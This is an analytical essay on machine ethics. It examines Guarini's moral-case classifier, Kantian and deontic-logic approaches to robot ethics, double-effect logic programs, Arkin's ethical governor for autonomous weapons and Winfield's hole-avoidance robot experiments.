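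The first published experiment, from 2006, was smaller. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reports that Guarini trained the network on 22 cases and then tested it on another 38. Wallach calls it "relatively good" at classifying them but gives no percentage. Its characteristic mistake was sex bias. The network could treat a killing by Jack or Jill more leniently than the same killing by the other, unless the training set had both doing exactly the same permissible and impermissible things.

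Guarini later found that the training method mattered a great deal. In straight training, the target output stays at zero until the network has received the whole case. In subcase training, the network also has to classify the case as it comes in, so a killing in self-defence already counts as permissible before the network receives the consequences. Some networks that could not learn by straight training learned by subcase training, which was always faster when both worked. By 2013 he was using 59 training cases and 267 test cases.

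### Revising a verdict with contrast cases

The 2006 network could classify cases but could not reconsider them or give reasons for its answers. People do both, often by comparing contrast cases, which are two cases that differ in a single respect. Suppose a man thinks that Jack may kill Jill if this saves many innocent people, but that Jill may not kill Jack with the same result. The only difference he can find is who kills whom. If he agrees that this is irrelevant, he has to give up one of his verdicts, although the comparison does not settle which one. Contrast cases also expose the network's bias, but someone outside the network has to make the comparison.

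A much harder pair comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 defence of abortion. You wake up in hospital connected to a violinist, who will die unless he has the use of your kidneys for nine months. Most readers agree that you may disconnect yourself. Thomson thought a pregnancy resulting from rape was similar enough that abortion must be permissible there too. Some opponents reply that disconnecting the violinist only allows him to die, whereas abortion kills. In the network's vocabulary, both cases have the consequence "freedom from imposed burden", but the verb differs according to whether someone is killed or allowed to die.

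Someone who keeps the two verdicts apart has to hold that killing is worse than letting die, at least here, while someone who changes her mind about abortion has to hold that the difference is too small to matter. Guarini concluded early on that particularists have some legitimate insights but underestimate the role of certain principles. Those principles seem hardest to avoid when revising a verdict. A network may sort cases without using any principle, but a person who changes a verdict for a reason appears to rely on a claim about what some feature contributes.

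Dancy replies that people do argue by comparing cases, but that a simpler case shows only how a feature might well work in the present one, not how it must. On his account, the violinist example could rightly change your mind about abortion without committing you to any general claim about killing. But an opponent can then always say that killing counts differently in this case, and unless the opponent has to explain why, the comparison loses most of its force.

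### A killing that lay near the permissible cases

Guarini trained the later network to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing someone for the same purpose as impermissible. He then examined how the network represented the two verdicts.

The values of the 24 hidden units at the end of a case define a point in 24-dimensional space, and cases that the network represents similarly lie close together. To see the arrangement, Guarini applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most. He drew each of the 326 cases as a cone whose position, size, tilt and colours showed the case's values along the first fourteen of these directions. Along the first one, the permissible cases fell on one side of zero and the impermissible cases on the other. The training data did not specify which cases were alike, and the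 similarity space was a by-product of learning to classify them.

In one notable case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, which spares her nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The case stands for an abortion after rape in a very difficult pregnancy. The network classified it as impermissible, as it was trained to, but by Guarini's measure it lay closer to the permissible cases than the impermissible ones. He suggests that people who condemn abortion after rape and are then surprised by the force of the violinist argument may likewise already represent the two cases as alike without being aware of it.

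Guarini used Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how scattered a cluster is. If a case lies 4 units from the centre of a cluster whose members typically lie 4 units out, and 3 units from the centre of one whose members typically lie 1 unit out, its distances are 1 and 3, so it counts as closer to the first cluster. This is often sensible, but a case can come out near the permissible cluster because the permissible cases are more varied. Guarini does rule out a different artefact, an imbalance in the examples, since across training and testing 37 cases combined killing with freedom from a burden and 37 combined letting die with it. He also says that other measures may give other results and that he is not committed to this one. But the comparison with Thomson's readers depends on this measure, and would be more convincing if the case stayed near the permissible ones under several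 measures.

### From the network to the philosophy

Guarini also tested the effect of individual features. He gave the trained network a case that was not in its training set, "Jack kills Jill" with no motive or consequence, and it classified the action as impermissible. He then replaced the verb with a string of numbers not used in training, leaving "Jill (blank) Jack and freedom from imposed burden results", and the network classified this as permissible. Killing seems to count against an action and freedom from a burden seems to count in favour of it, with killing having the stronger effect when both are present.

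The similarity space fits this reading. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved a case towards the impermissible end of the first component. Self-defence, freedom from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way. Among the permissible cases, freedom from a burden and saving many innocents each raised the score on the fifth component, and the two together raised it further.

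His case against Dancy can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Dancy suggests that a neural network could learn to classify new moral cases without general standards of any kind, including contributory ones.
2. The Moral Case Classifier did learn to classify new cases, and nobody gave it a moral rule.
3. The best explanation of its answers and its similarity space is that features push its verdicts in constant directions, and a contributory standard is a statement of such a direction.
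4. If features had no standing tendencies at all, a learner would have nothing to carry over to a new case and would have to store every verdict separately.
5. So neural networks do not support a particularism that rejects contributory standards.

The second premise is secure. The third requires only a weak kind of standard, one that fixes the direction of a feature's contribution but lets the amount vary. The evidence is reasonably good, but the test with the blank verb is weaker than it looks. A string of numbers that the network has never seen still activates the hidden units, so it isn't neutral, and a different string might produce a different answer. Testing a few hundred different blanks would settle whether the result depends on the string chosen.

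The training set is a bigger problem. All 37 cases of killing to escape a burden were classed as impermissible, and all 37 cases of letting die were classed as permissible. If no feature counts for an action in one example and against it in another, the network has no opportunity to learn that a feature can do this. With other examples, it could. Suppose illegality adds a fixed amount to an action's score. That amount would have to be negative in ordinary cases but positive in Dancy's protest example, so no fixed amount works. A hidden unit that responds only when illegality and protest occur together can correct for this, and training can produce such a unit. The features in Guarini's network may therefore always count in the same direction because he, like most people, thinks killing always counts against an action.

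The fourth premise doesn't depend on the network, and it targets an extreme view. Guarini distinguishes three kinds of holism. In the most radical, killing-to-escape-a-burden contributes as an indivisible whole. In the next, the parts contribute separately but have no tendencies outside the particular case. Dancy holds the third, moderate kind, in which features have a default direction that other features can cancel or reverse, so these defaults can carry over to new cases. The network's behaviour counts most clearly against the first kind, which Dancy does not defend.

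Guarini uses a thought experiment against the moderate view. A large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, with many people trapped behind him. In one version they can get out only by killing him, in another by gravely wounding him, and in a third by asking him to make a little effort. Even people who would permit all three find the killing more like the wounding than like the request. This makes sense if killing still counts against the action when the lives saved outweigh it, but is puzzling if saving lives has cancelled its weight. The argument is good, probably better than anything from the similarity space, though a philosopher could have thought of it without a computer. It also doesn't fully refute Dancy, because it shows only that killing still counts against the action in the cave, not that every feature counts the same way in every case.

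### What 57 units can show about people

Dancy made a claim about what is possible, so one network that relies on constant directions cannot refute it. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) notes that holism even allows some considerations to be reasons of the same force and direction in every case. Guarini has shown that this network is not the example Dancy needed, which matters because pointing to neural networks in general had seemed to be enough. In his 2010 article, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini accordingly writes of raising doubts and concerns about Dancy's suggestion.

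A few dozen cases about Jack and Jill also cannot establish how people reason. Guarini calls the network a "crude, simplistic, toy-like approximation" of fast, unreflective classification, and says elsewhere that he is not suggesting it is biologically plausible. Like Truth-Teller, the network has the difficulty that it starts from phrases somebody has already picked out as relevant. Guarini gives the example of a rape and an enslavement, whose descriptions may have no words in common. A person who learns the concept of autonomy may suddenly see both as violations of it, but the network would need new descriptions and further training.

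Guarini defends such simple models on the grounds that they are clear enough to criticise and that what people can do limits what they ought to do. His model also brings out a position that is easy to miss when the debate is about principles stated in sentences. He calls a standard surveyable if it is short enough for a person to use in conscious reasoning. Features might have strong tendencies that people need in order to learn to classify cases, but with so many exceptions that a full list would fill a thousand volumes. Generalists would then be right that moral judgment depends on something general, even though no usable principle states it, as particularists claim. Guarini doesn't claim that this is true of people or even of his network.

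### Why accuracy is the wrong main criterion

A perfect score on the test cases for the Moral Case Classifier would not have helped to decide between Dancy and his opponents, because both sides expect networks to be able to succeed. Dancy predicted that networks could learn to classify, and his opponents think that a network can do so by picking up general standards. Accuracy matters here only as a minimum requirement, because a network that fails on new cases has not generalised, so there is no success to explain.

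A bias about whether the killer is called Jack or Jill matters much more in a machine with a practical purpose. It would disqualify an adviser, and the same goes for Delphi, a much larger system that also learns from examples. In Guarini's model, the bias is a reason to balance the training set. It is also a small piece of evidence that a system that learns from examples has to learn which features are irrelevant.

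The better criterion is whether the model would have behaved differently if the rival theory were true. Guarini's analysis has not yet met this criterion, because he did not apply it to a network that had learned reversals. A researcher could train the same 57 units on cases in which some features favour an action in some contexts and count against it in others, then check whether the network still classifies new cases correctly and whether the analysis detects the reversals. If the network succeeded on new combinations of those features, Dancy would have a real, though very simple, example. If the network needed separate training for each combination, Guarini's point about storing every verdict would gain experimental support.

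A later study by Guarini and Benko, *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, is closer to this design because it compares two networks that classify moral situations. In one network, the order in which information arrives can affect the result, which is plainly a fault in some cases. But that network also had advantages over the other in learning and tolerating noise. The study suggests that the mechanism behind the fault may also be useful. A researcher who ranked the two networks only by their errors could easily miss this.

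## Kantian machines and deontic logic: what a formal proof establishes

Guarini's network learned from examples without being given a principle. Three proposals from 2006 and 2007 start from principles instead. Each proposal expresses a moral test, a code or a doctrine in a formal language and considers what a computer could derive from it. The main attraction is certainty. GenEth's driving rule did well in its test with ethicists but still allowed a car to hit a child, whereas a proof covers every case that fits its premises, including cases nobody thought to test.

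### Could a computer apply Kant's test?

Under Kant's test, an agent may act on a maxim only if the agent could will it as a universal law. The test appeals to programmers because it seems to depend on the form of the maxim and to require no list of good and bad acts. The philosopher Thomas Powers examines the idea in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006). The machine would take a maxim, replace "I" with "everyone", and use the result to classify the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Powers considers three accounts of how the test works, which he calls mere consistency, commonsense practical reasoning and coherency.

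On the first account, the machine looks for a contradiction by plain deduction, but it would not find one even in the case of the false promise. A dishonest borrower's universalised maxim is that everyone who needs money makes false promises to get it, and we can describe such a world without logical contradiction. Kant's contradiction depends on a further fact about how people would respond. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, a paper for the 2005 AAAI symposium, Powers had already warned that the test might be vacuous because it would forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. It would reject a plan to keep all one's promises and break some of them, but not a plan to rob anyone weaker than oneself.

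On the second account, the machine also has background knowledge about how people behave. Such knowledge has exceptions, which ordinary logic handles badly because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A nonmonotonic logic allows a new premise to do so. For example, a program may conclude that a friend will come to dinner because she promised to, then withdraw the conclusion when the fact that she is in hospital is added. If the program also has the rule that people stop believing promises when everyone breaks them, it can finally reject the borrower's maxim.

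But the test now rules out harmless plans too. Suppose a woman shops on Tuesday mornings because the shops are empty then. If everyone did this, the shops would be full and her plan would fail, just as the borrower's would. A programmer could add an exception for harmless plans, but the program would then need a way to identify them, which is a large part of what the test was supposed to provide. To confirm a conclusion, the program would also have to establish that no exception applies, and in the more expressive nonmonotonic logics no procedure can confirm every conclusion that follows.

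On the third account, the machine compares each new maxim with those it has already accepted, much as a person revises a set of beliefs when a new one conflicts with it. The difficulty is that the result can depend on the order in which the machine considers the maxims. Suppose one maxim is never to reveal a patient's secrets, another is to warn anyone in danger, and a patient confides that he is going to attack his brother. The machine would keep whichever maxim it had accepted first and reject the other. Powers recognises that the machine would need rules of priority for accepting maxims. Without them, a machine whose first maxim was to obey its owner in everything could reject every later maxim that limited its obedience and still be coherent.

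Powers assessed the prospects for a Kantian machine but did not offer a system, so the example of the woman who shops on Tuesdays is a problem for anyone who builds one but doesn't refute his paper. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, list four formal models of Kant's categorical imperative that others published between 2007 and 2022, though at least one of these concerns Kant's ban on treating people merely as means. Programmers can therefore compute something Kantian, but they still have to decide what background knowledge to add.

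Hooker and Kim try to derive more from consistency by applying it to an agent's reasons. They argue that because people act for reasons, every action has an if–then form, which suits machine instructions. In *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, McDonald (2022) objects to related work by Kim, Hooker and Thomas Donaldson, arguing that Kantian ethics in this kind of logic requires more of machines than is feasible. Kant's standard example of the borrower suggests why this might be so, since even that case requires a good understanding of how people respond to broken promises.

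### A logic for what robots ought to do

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) propose that a robot should perform an action only if it can prove that the action is permissible under an ethical code that people have chosen. They express no preference between codes. A hospital could combine them, with a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and a stricter one for mercy killing.

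The proofs use deontic logic, which is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The standard version adds one operator to ordinary logic: ○P means that it ought to be the case that P. An act is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, and permissible if it is not forbidden. Three principles govern the operator:

- If P is a theorem, then ○P.
- If ○(P → Q) and ○P, then ○Q.
- If ○P, then it is not the case that ○¬P.

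The third principle rules out conflicting obligations. None of the three principles mentions agents, so the logic can express that a patient ought to be free of pain, but not which of two robots ought to fetch the drug. Bringsjord and his colleagues therefore use a logic by the philosopher John Horty that has operators for agents. We can replace their symbols with Ought₁(P) for "robot R1 ought to see to it that P" and Does₁(P) for "robot R1 sees to it that P", and likewise for R2.

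To apply the method, human overseers first choose an ethical code, and somebody translates it into formulas. The programmers add general truths with no moral content, such as facts about the order of events in time, and particular facts, such as the floor plan of the hospital. For every meaningful action, the robot needs a proof from these premises that the action is at least permissible. If the software cannot settle the question, the robot stops and people work on the proof with an interactive theorem prover. The proofs follow the steps of human reasoning so that an overseer can check them in ordinary English.

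Bringsjord and colleagues argue that formal proof is a better basis for trust than testing, because a program can pass every test and still fail on the next case. They say they see no other approach that could work, though they don't claim that none exists.

### Two robots in intensive care

Their example concerns two robots on a night shift. R1 looks after a patient on life support who should recover. R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very expensive drug. R1 could switch off the life support without authorisation, to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise die (call this *term*). R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money (*delay*). There are four candidate codes:

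- J → Ought₁(term)
- J* → J and Ought₂(delay)
- O → Ought₂(not delay)
- O* → O and Ought₁(not term)

J is a harsh utilitarian code that governs only R1, and J* extends it to R2. O is a more ordinary code that governs only R2, and O* extends it to R1. Bringsjord and his colleagues also rank the four possible outcomes:

| R1 | R2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps life support on | Gives the drug | Best |
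| Keeps life support on | Delays the drug | Bad |
| Switches life support off | Gives the drug | Very bad |
| Switches life support off | Delays the drug | Worst |

To connect obligation with behaviour, the proof uses a further premise that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, then it does see to it that P. Such a doubled obligation is called "stringent". The codes contain only single obligations, so Bringsjord and his colleagues also have to assume that these are stringent.

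A proof that O* leads to the best outcome then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that O* is in force.
2. By the definition of O*, code O is also in force, and Ought₁(not term).
3. By the definition of O, Ought₂(not delay).
4. Both obligations are stringent, so Does₁(not term) and Does₂(not delay).
5. By the ranking of outcomes, the result is the best one.

The same query fails for the other three codes. Under J and J*, R1 switches off the life support. Code O requires nothing wrong, but it places no obligation on R1, so the best outcome may still occur but nobody can prove that it will. This result is modestly useful, because a hospital that adopted O might easily believe it had dealt with the problem.

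Bringsjord and his colleagues report that they implemented the example, and they explain how to check it with any standard theorem prover. The example therefore works as a proof of concept for mechanical reasoning about rival codes. They also write that neither robot can perform a misdeed if O* is in force, but this is true only under the proof's assumptions.

### The premises behind the guarantee

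The most important assumption is that the ethical code is right. Suppose an overseer accepted the utilitarian case for organ harvesting, cared more about the hospital's budget than about pain, and swapped the labels "best" and "worst" in the table. The same proof method would then select J*, just as validly as before, because only J* guarantees that R1 switches off the life support and R2 delays the drug. Bringsjord and his colleagues accept that the choice belongs to people, and they, not the logic, supplied the sensible ranking in their example.

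The proof also assumes that the robots do what they ought to do. Such assumptions are normal in engineering, but someone has to make them true by building a robot whose software and motors obey the ethical code. Checking the robot's program is a separate task, for which engineers can use methods such as model checking.

The robot must also have a correct description of the world. Suppose a clerk mistakenly records that the family and doctors have authorised the withdrawal of life support. O* forbids R1 to switch off life support only when there is no authorisation, so R1 could produce a flawless proof that nothing in its code forbids switching it off, and the patient would die. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues more generally that a robot needs much more than ethical reasoning. It must also infer what people believe and intend, and solve the frame problem, which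 is how to keep track of what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged.

Bruce McLaren said that ethical principles are too abstract to apply by deduction. The hospital example avoids this problem because its codes refer directly to the actions *term* and *delay*. In a real hospital, somebody would have to work out which of thousands of possible actions count as harming a patient before the proof could start.

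### When people break the rules, and when time is short

Bringsjord and his colleagues discuss three threats to their method. The first is that robots will work alongside people who fail in their duties. They illustrate it with a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Let s mean that a surgeon called Jones performs a lifesaving operation, and t that he tells the patient he is going to. The following four statements could easily all be true:

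1. ○s (Jones ought to operate.)
2. ○(s → t) (It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient.)
3. ¬s → ○¬t (If he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.)
4. ¬s (He does not operate.)

The first two premises give ○t, by the second principle of standard deontic logic. The last two give ○¬t. These cannot both hold under the third principle, so an ordinary lapse by a surgeon has produced a contradiction.

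In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If a robot's rules contradicted each other and it acted on whatever it could prove permissible, it could prove that it may switch off the life support, so requiring a proof would protect nobody. Bringsjord and his colleagues reply that some deontic logics can handle duties that arise when someone has broken another duty, and that they were working on adapting and mechanising these logics. That is a reasonable reply for a research programme, but a hospital would need the finished logic before it used the robots.

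The second threat is speed, because proofs are generally slower to find in more expressive logics, and even Asimov's first law needs a more expressive logic than the hospital example does. Bringsjord and his colleagues estimate that a realistic set of premises would contain at most four million formulas, and argue that existing systems could reason over that many fast enough.

How quickly R1 must finish a proof depends on the emergency. If a breathing tube comes loose, R1 may have only a minute or two to reconnect it. Stopping to consult people is safe when doing nothing is harmless, as when R1 is deciding whether to harvest organs. With a loose tube, waiting for a proof could kill the patient. The proposal requires robots to perform obligatory actions as well as avoid forbidden ones, but proving that an action is obligatory is of little use if the proof comes too late to act on.

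Finally, the method works only where people can formulate a code. Bringsjord and his colleagues recommend that nobody deploy robots in life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can state the governing principles in clear English. They therefore do not promise a robot that behaves well everywhere, and they would keep robots out of some places altogether.

### Killing as a means and killing as a side effect

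Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya built programs that apply the doctrine of double effect. In the version they use, a person may cause harm as a foreseen side effect of an act that leads to a greater good, but may not harm someone as an intended means to that good. *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2007) applies the doctrine to six trolley problems. In each, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody does something that kills one.

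A prospective logic program looks ahead. It supposes each available action in turn, derives the consequences, discards the scenarios that break a constraint, and then chooses among those that are left. In the footbridge case, Ian can stop the trolley only by shoving a heavy man, whom the program calls John, onto the track. The program reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that Ian shoves John.
2. John is then on the track.
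3. John is heavy, so the trolley stops.
4. John is human, so one person dies.
5. A human being has stopped the trolley and died, so the five live and there is one intentional killing.
6. A constraint excludes every scenario that contains an intentional killing, so the program discards this one.

Only one scenario remains, in which Ian watches and five people die. In the bystander case, Hank can turn the trolley onto a side track where one man is standing. The program records this man's death as unintentional, so both of Hank's options satisfy the constraint. It then compares one death with five and chooses to turn the trolley. Pereira and Saptawijaya also tried a version of the footbridge case in which both the man and a rock are next to Ian, and the program correctly chose to shove the rock.

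In all six cases, the program's answers match the judgments that most people gave in experiments. But the programmers decided in advance which killings were intentional. The rule behind step 5 contains the label "intentional killing", and the corresponding rule for Hank contains "not intentional". If we changed the label in Hank's case, the program would let the five die. The derivation is valid with either label, but the programmers settled the difficult philosophical question of what makes a death a means rather than a side effect before the derivation started. A better program might work this out by checking whether the five would still survive if the one man were not there. They would in Hank's case, but not in Ian's.

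The program also matches human judgment slightly less closely than it appears to. People said that Hank *may* throw the switch, which leaves open that he may also leave it alone. The program at first keeps both options, which fits that judgment, but its final choice keeps only the switch. It makes that choice by counting deaths, so it would also turn a trolley away from five people and towards four. The version of the doctrine that Zhong and colleagues give requires the benefit to outweigh the harm significantly, and a net saving of one life may not be enough.

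Since the programmers knew the verdicts when they wrote the rules, the six matches are weak evidence that the program would predict people's judgments in new cases. They do show that a few lines of logic can express the doctrine and that the coded version has the expected consequences. Pereira and Saptawijaya claimed little more than this. They called the work a preliminary attempt and wanted to develop a toolkit for encoding whatever moral rules people chose, perhaps for teaching or for testing moral theories.

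*Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics* (2015) continues in this direction and describes its software as a proof of concept. It adds the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism and the doctrine of triple effect. Triple effect differs from double effect on the loop case, in which the trolley turns onto a side track that rejoins the main one and is stopped by the body of a man on the side track. Under double effect, turning the trolley is wrong because the man's death is a means, but triple effect permits it. A toolkit that can run both doctrines can make this difference precise, but a successful run of either program is not evidence that its doctrine is correct.

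### Do these frameworks lack principles?

Anderson and Anderson briefly discuss the work on deontic and prospective logic in their paper on GenEth. They accept it as further evidence that ethics is computable. But they object that these systems are so general that they follow no particular ethical theory, and therefore don't provide the principles that autonomous machines need.

This is accurate about Bringsjord and his colleagues, but they would hardly see it as an objection, because they set out to provide technology that supports other people's ethical preferences. It is less fair to Pereira and Saptawijaya. Their toolkit is meant to be general, but their trolley programs contain a principle that produces definite answers. The Andersons' real disagreement with both groups is about where principles should come from. The Andersons want to derive them from ethicists' judgments about cases,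 while the logicians expect someone to supply them.

The two kinds of work could complement each other. GenEth produces a rule but tests it on very few cases, while a theorem prover can check a rule in every case, but somebody has to supply the rule. An engineer could use the prover to check whether GenEth's driving rule ever ranks an action above an alternative that scores 4 higher on preventing harm to people. It does, because the lane clause contains no condition about harm, and the prover could produce the driver who swerves to avoid a child as an example. An ethicist would still have to decide what to change. If the ethicist required the car never to do worse on preventing harm, the prover could check the new rule against that requirement for every combination of scores, but the ethicist would have to judge whether the requirement was too strict for a driver who brakes hard to avoid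 a dog and slightly hurts a passenger.

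## Arkin's governor and Winfield's robots: testing and verifying an ethical layer

A proof that a robot ought to leave the life support on protects the patient only if the robot's software and motors act on it. Two roboticists tried to ensure this with an ethical layer, a separate component that checks the actions a robot's controller proposes before the robot carries them out. Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, built one that compares proposed attacks with the laws of war, and tested it in simulation. Alan Winfield, of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, built one that predicts what each action will do to the people nearby, and tested it on small robots. He then worked with two computer scientists to check a version of it by formal verification, which Arnold and Scheutz prefer to a moral Turing test.

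### How the governor blocks an attack

Arkin developed his ethical governor between 2007 and 2009 for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. He named it after the governor of a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, describe it as a separate module that intercepts the controller's commands and examines any that involve lethal force. It works roughly as follows:

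1. Other parts of the system supply statements about the situation, for example that the target is a convoy or that it is close to a hospital.
2. The governor blocks the attack unless the identification of the target is certain enough.
3. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies.
4. It blocks the attack if no obligation applies.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would keep the damage to civilians and buildings within an acceptable limit, and blocks the attack if it finds none.

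The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement for the mission. One prohibition forbids attacks close to a cultural landmark, such as a religious building or a historic monument. The obligations come from the rules of engagement, so under the fourth step the robot may attack only what its orders require it to. A soldier has more freedom, since the laws of war let him fire at a lawful target without obliging him to.

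The limit in the fifth step depends on a rating of the target's military importance from 1 to 5. At a rating of 1 the prototype tolerates no collateral damage, and at 5 it tolerates a high level. Arkin's group invented these values for the demonstration.

### A funeral and a convoy

The group demonstrated the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft armed with missiles and 500-pound bombs. They set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

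In one scenario, enemy soldiers are attending a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack and reports which prohibition it applied. In another, an enemy convoy is passing between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. No prohibition rules out the attack, and the rules of engagement require the aircraft to attack convoys. The governor rejects release positions from which a bomb would damage either building and finds one that spares both, although the bomb might still kill the people in the taxi.

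The governor might have spared the taxi too. It starts with the most effective weapon, compares the release positions from which that weapon would destroy the target, and keeps the one that does the least damage. It tries a less effective weapon only if that damage is still unacceptable. In the invented figures, the bomb is 90% effective against a small convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet, while a missile is 20% effective and endangers civilians within 20 feet. Because the bomb had an acceptable position, the program did not try the missile. It therefore minimises civilian casualties only for the chosen weapon. A commander might defend putting effectiveness first, but that is a moral choice, and it is easy to miss because it is built into the order of the search.

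The two scenarios show that a program can apply coded prohibitions and obligations to a proposed attack, but not whether the statements in the first step would be true in a real war. Arkin's group openly assumed that a robot could identify its targets accurately, and Dennis and Fisher point out that the scenarios supplied the necessary information in advance.

### Could such a robot behave better than a soldier?

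In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin writes that he doesn't expect robots to be perfectly ethical in battle, but is convinced that they can do better than human soldiers. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure. It also feels no fear or anger, and may one day have better sensors than a person.

Arkin supports the comparison with a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, by damaging property or hitting or kicking people when it wasn't necessary. The survey also found that 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and fewer than half would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

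The survey is good evidence that soldiers set a low standard and that anger is part of the problem. A robot would not feel anger, but it could still kill more civilians by mistaking them for fighters. Suppose that 1,000 civilians come within range. A soldier kills 10 after mistaking them for fighters and another 10 in anger. A robot never fires at anyone it has classified as a civilian, but it mistakes 50 for fighters and kills them. It kills 30 more civilians than the soldier.

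Supporting Arkin's hope would require an error rate for robots as well as for soldiers, and the simulation could not provide one because it assumed correct identification. It supports the hope only by showing that one necessary part can work. Arkin called the research "very preliminary", and in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* he describes it as "baby-steps" and denies that it provides a solution anyone could use in the field.

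Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, makes the most important criticism, arguing that the governor is only a "back-end system" that depends on information from systems nobody has built. Suppose wedding guests are driving through open country in a line of trucks, and the recognition software reports an enemy convoy. Given that report, no prohibition applies and there is an obligation to attack, so the governor approves the bombing. It has applied its rules correctly to false information, as the hospital robot did when it relied on a clerk's false record.

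Sharkey adds that the governor's calculations address only the easy part of proportionality, choosing the weapon and aim that do the least collateral damage. If a school with 200 children is near the target, such software might reduce the deaths to 50. The hard part is deciding whether the military gain justifies an attack at all. The governor does this with a table that sets how much damage is acceptable for each level of importance, but people wrote the table and rated the target, so the judgment is theirs. Sharkey goes too far only when he says that the governor has no inference engine, since the prototype used a small logic interpreter to evaluate its constraints.

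Arkin concedes much of this. He lists recognising targets, the wounded and people who have surrendered among the "profound technological challenges" that remain. But he replies that saying a machine cannot do something doesn't make it true, and he sees no fundamental scientific barrier. He also wants to limit where such weapons operate, and in a later exchange he recommends them only for specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or protecting a perimeter. Under what he calls "bounded morality", a robot on such a mission has to meet moral standards only in the situations it was designed for.

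This is a good defence of the research, though it wouldn't support a claim that the governor is a usable tool. Arkin made no such claim, and he supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology meets international standards. Sharkey wants a permanent ban, partly because he suspects that no computer will ever distinguish civilians from fighters as well as people can. Computer vision has improved greatly since 2012, so some of his examples are out of date. The simulation cannot settle the disagreement, however, because it did not test recognition.

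### Simulating every action before choosing one

A governor that only vetoes attacks would do nothing for someone about to have an accident, because it has no rule against standing by. Winfield's design can make a robot abandon its task and intervene.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, imagine a person near a robot walking towards a hole. A component called the consequence engine simulates how each of the robot's possible actions would affect the robot and the person, and scores the danger to each of them. Safety scores 0, a low-speed collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10.

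| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and to the left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and to the right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot then chooses an action by a simple rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. In the table, only moving ahead and to the right keeps the person out of the hole, so the robot moves into the person's path and risks a collision.

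The rule gives the robot's own safety no weight whenever its choice of action affects the person's safety. The robot would have to drive into the hole if that were the only way to spare someone a gentle bump. This may be right for a cheap robot, but not for an ambulance robot on its way to another patient.

Winfield (2014) wrote on his blog that "even minimally ethical robots could be useful", though he said he was not claiming the robot was ethical in a sense an ethicist might accept. The article describes the experiments as a proof of principle.

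### One person in danger, then two

The team tested the design on e-pucks, small and simple mobile robots. One e-puck had the consequence engine, and another, called H, stood in for the person. H could steer around obstacles but could not detect the hole, a virtual square 60 cm wide. A tracking system supplied each robot's position, and a laptop ran the simulations.

The robot had many more options than the four in the table. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 destinations, each for ten seconds into the future. This was the limit because the simulator ran at 600 times real time, which allowed 300 simulated seconds in each half second. The team also replaced the simple rule with a numerical score for each destination. Destinations closer to the robot's goal scored higher, but when the engine predicted danger for H, a stronger term favoured destinations close to H.

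| Trial | Result |
|---|---|
| Robot alone | Avoided the hole every time |
| One proxy human (H) | Diverted H from the hole every time |
| Two proxy humans, 33 runs | Saved both in 3 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14 |

The article reports that, in the last trial, the robot saved at least one proxy in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The counts in the table come from these percentages and agree with a *New Scientist* report, quoted by Gizmodo, that both proxies fell in 14 runs. The robot saved 22 of the 66 proxies in total.

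The single-proxy trial establishes the proof of principle, but it depended on H's own obstacle avoidance. The robot only drove into H's path, and H turned away to avoid it. A person looking at a phone might walk into the robot, or walk around it and into the hole.

In the trial with two proxies, both started at the same distance from the hole and headed straight for it. Nothing in the engine favoured either proxy, and it started afresh every half second, with no memory of which one the robot had been approaching. In the worst runs the robot headed for both and reached neither in time. It had made no lasting decision, although the *New Scientist* report says that it was "fretting over its decision". The successes were largely due to noise. Small differences in starting position and timing sometimes led the engine to detect danger to one proxy first, which gave the robot time to reach it.

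Winfield and his colleagues chose not to add a rule for breaking ties because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That is a good reason for caution when a robot must choose between saving a child and saving an adult, but a weaker one in the case they tested, where the two proxies were identical. Choosing one at random and sticking to the choice would probably have saved at least one in nearly every run, and it is hard to think of a moral theory on which losing both would be better.

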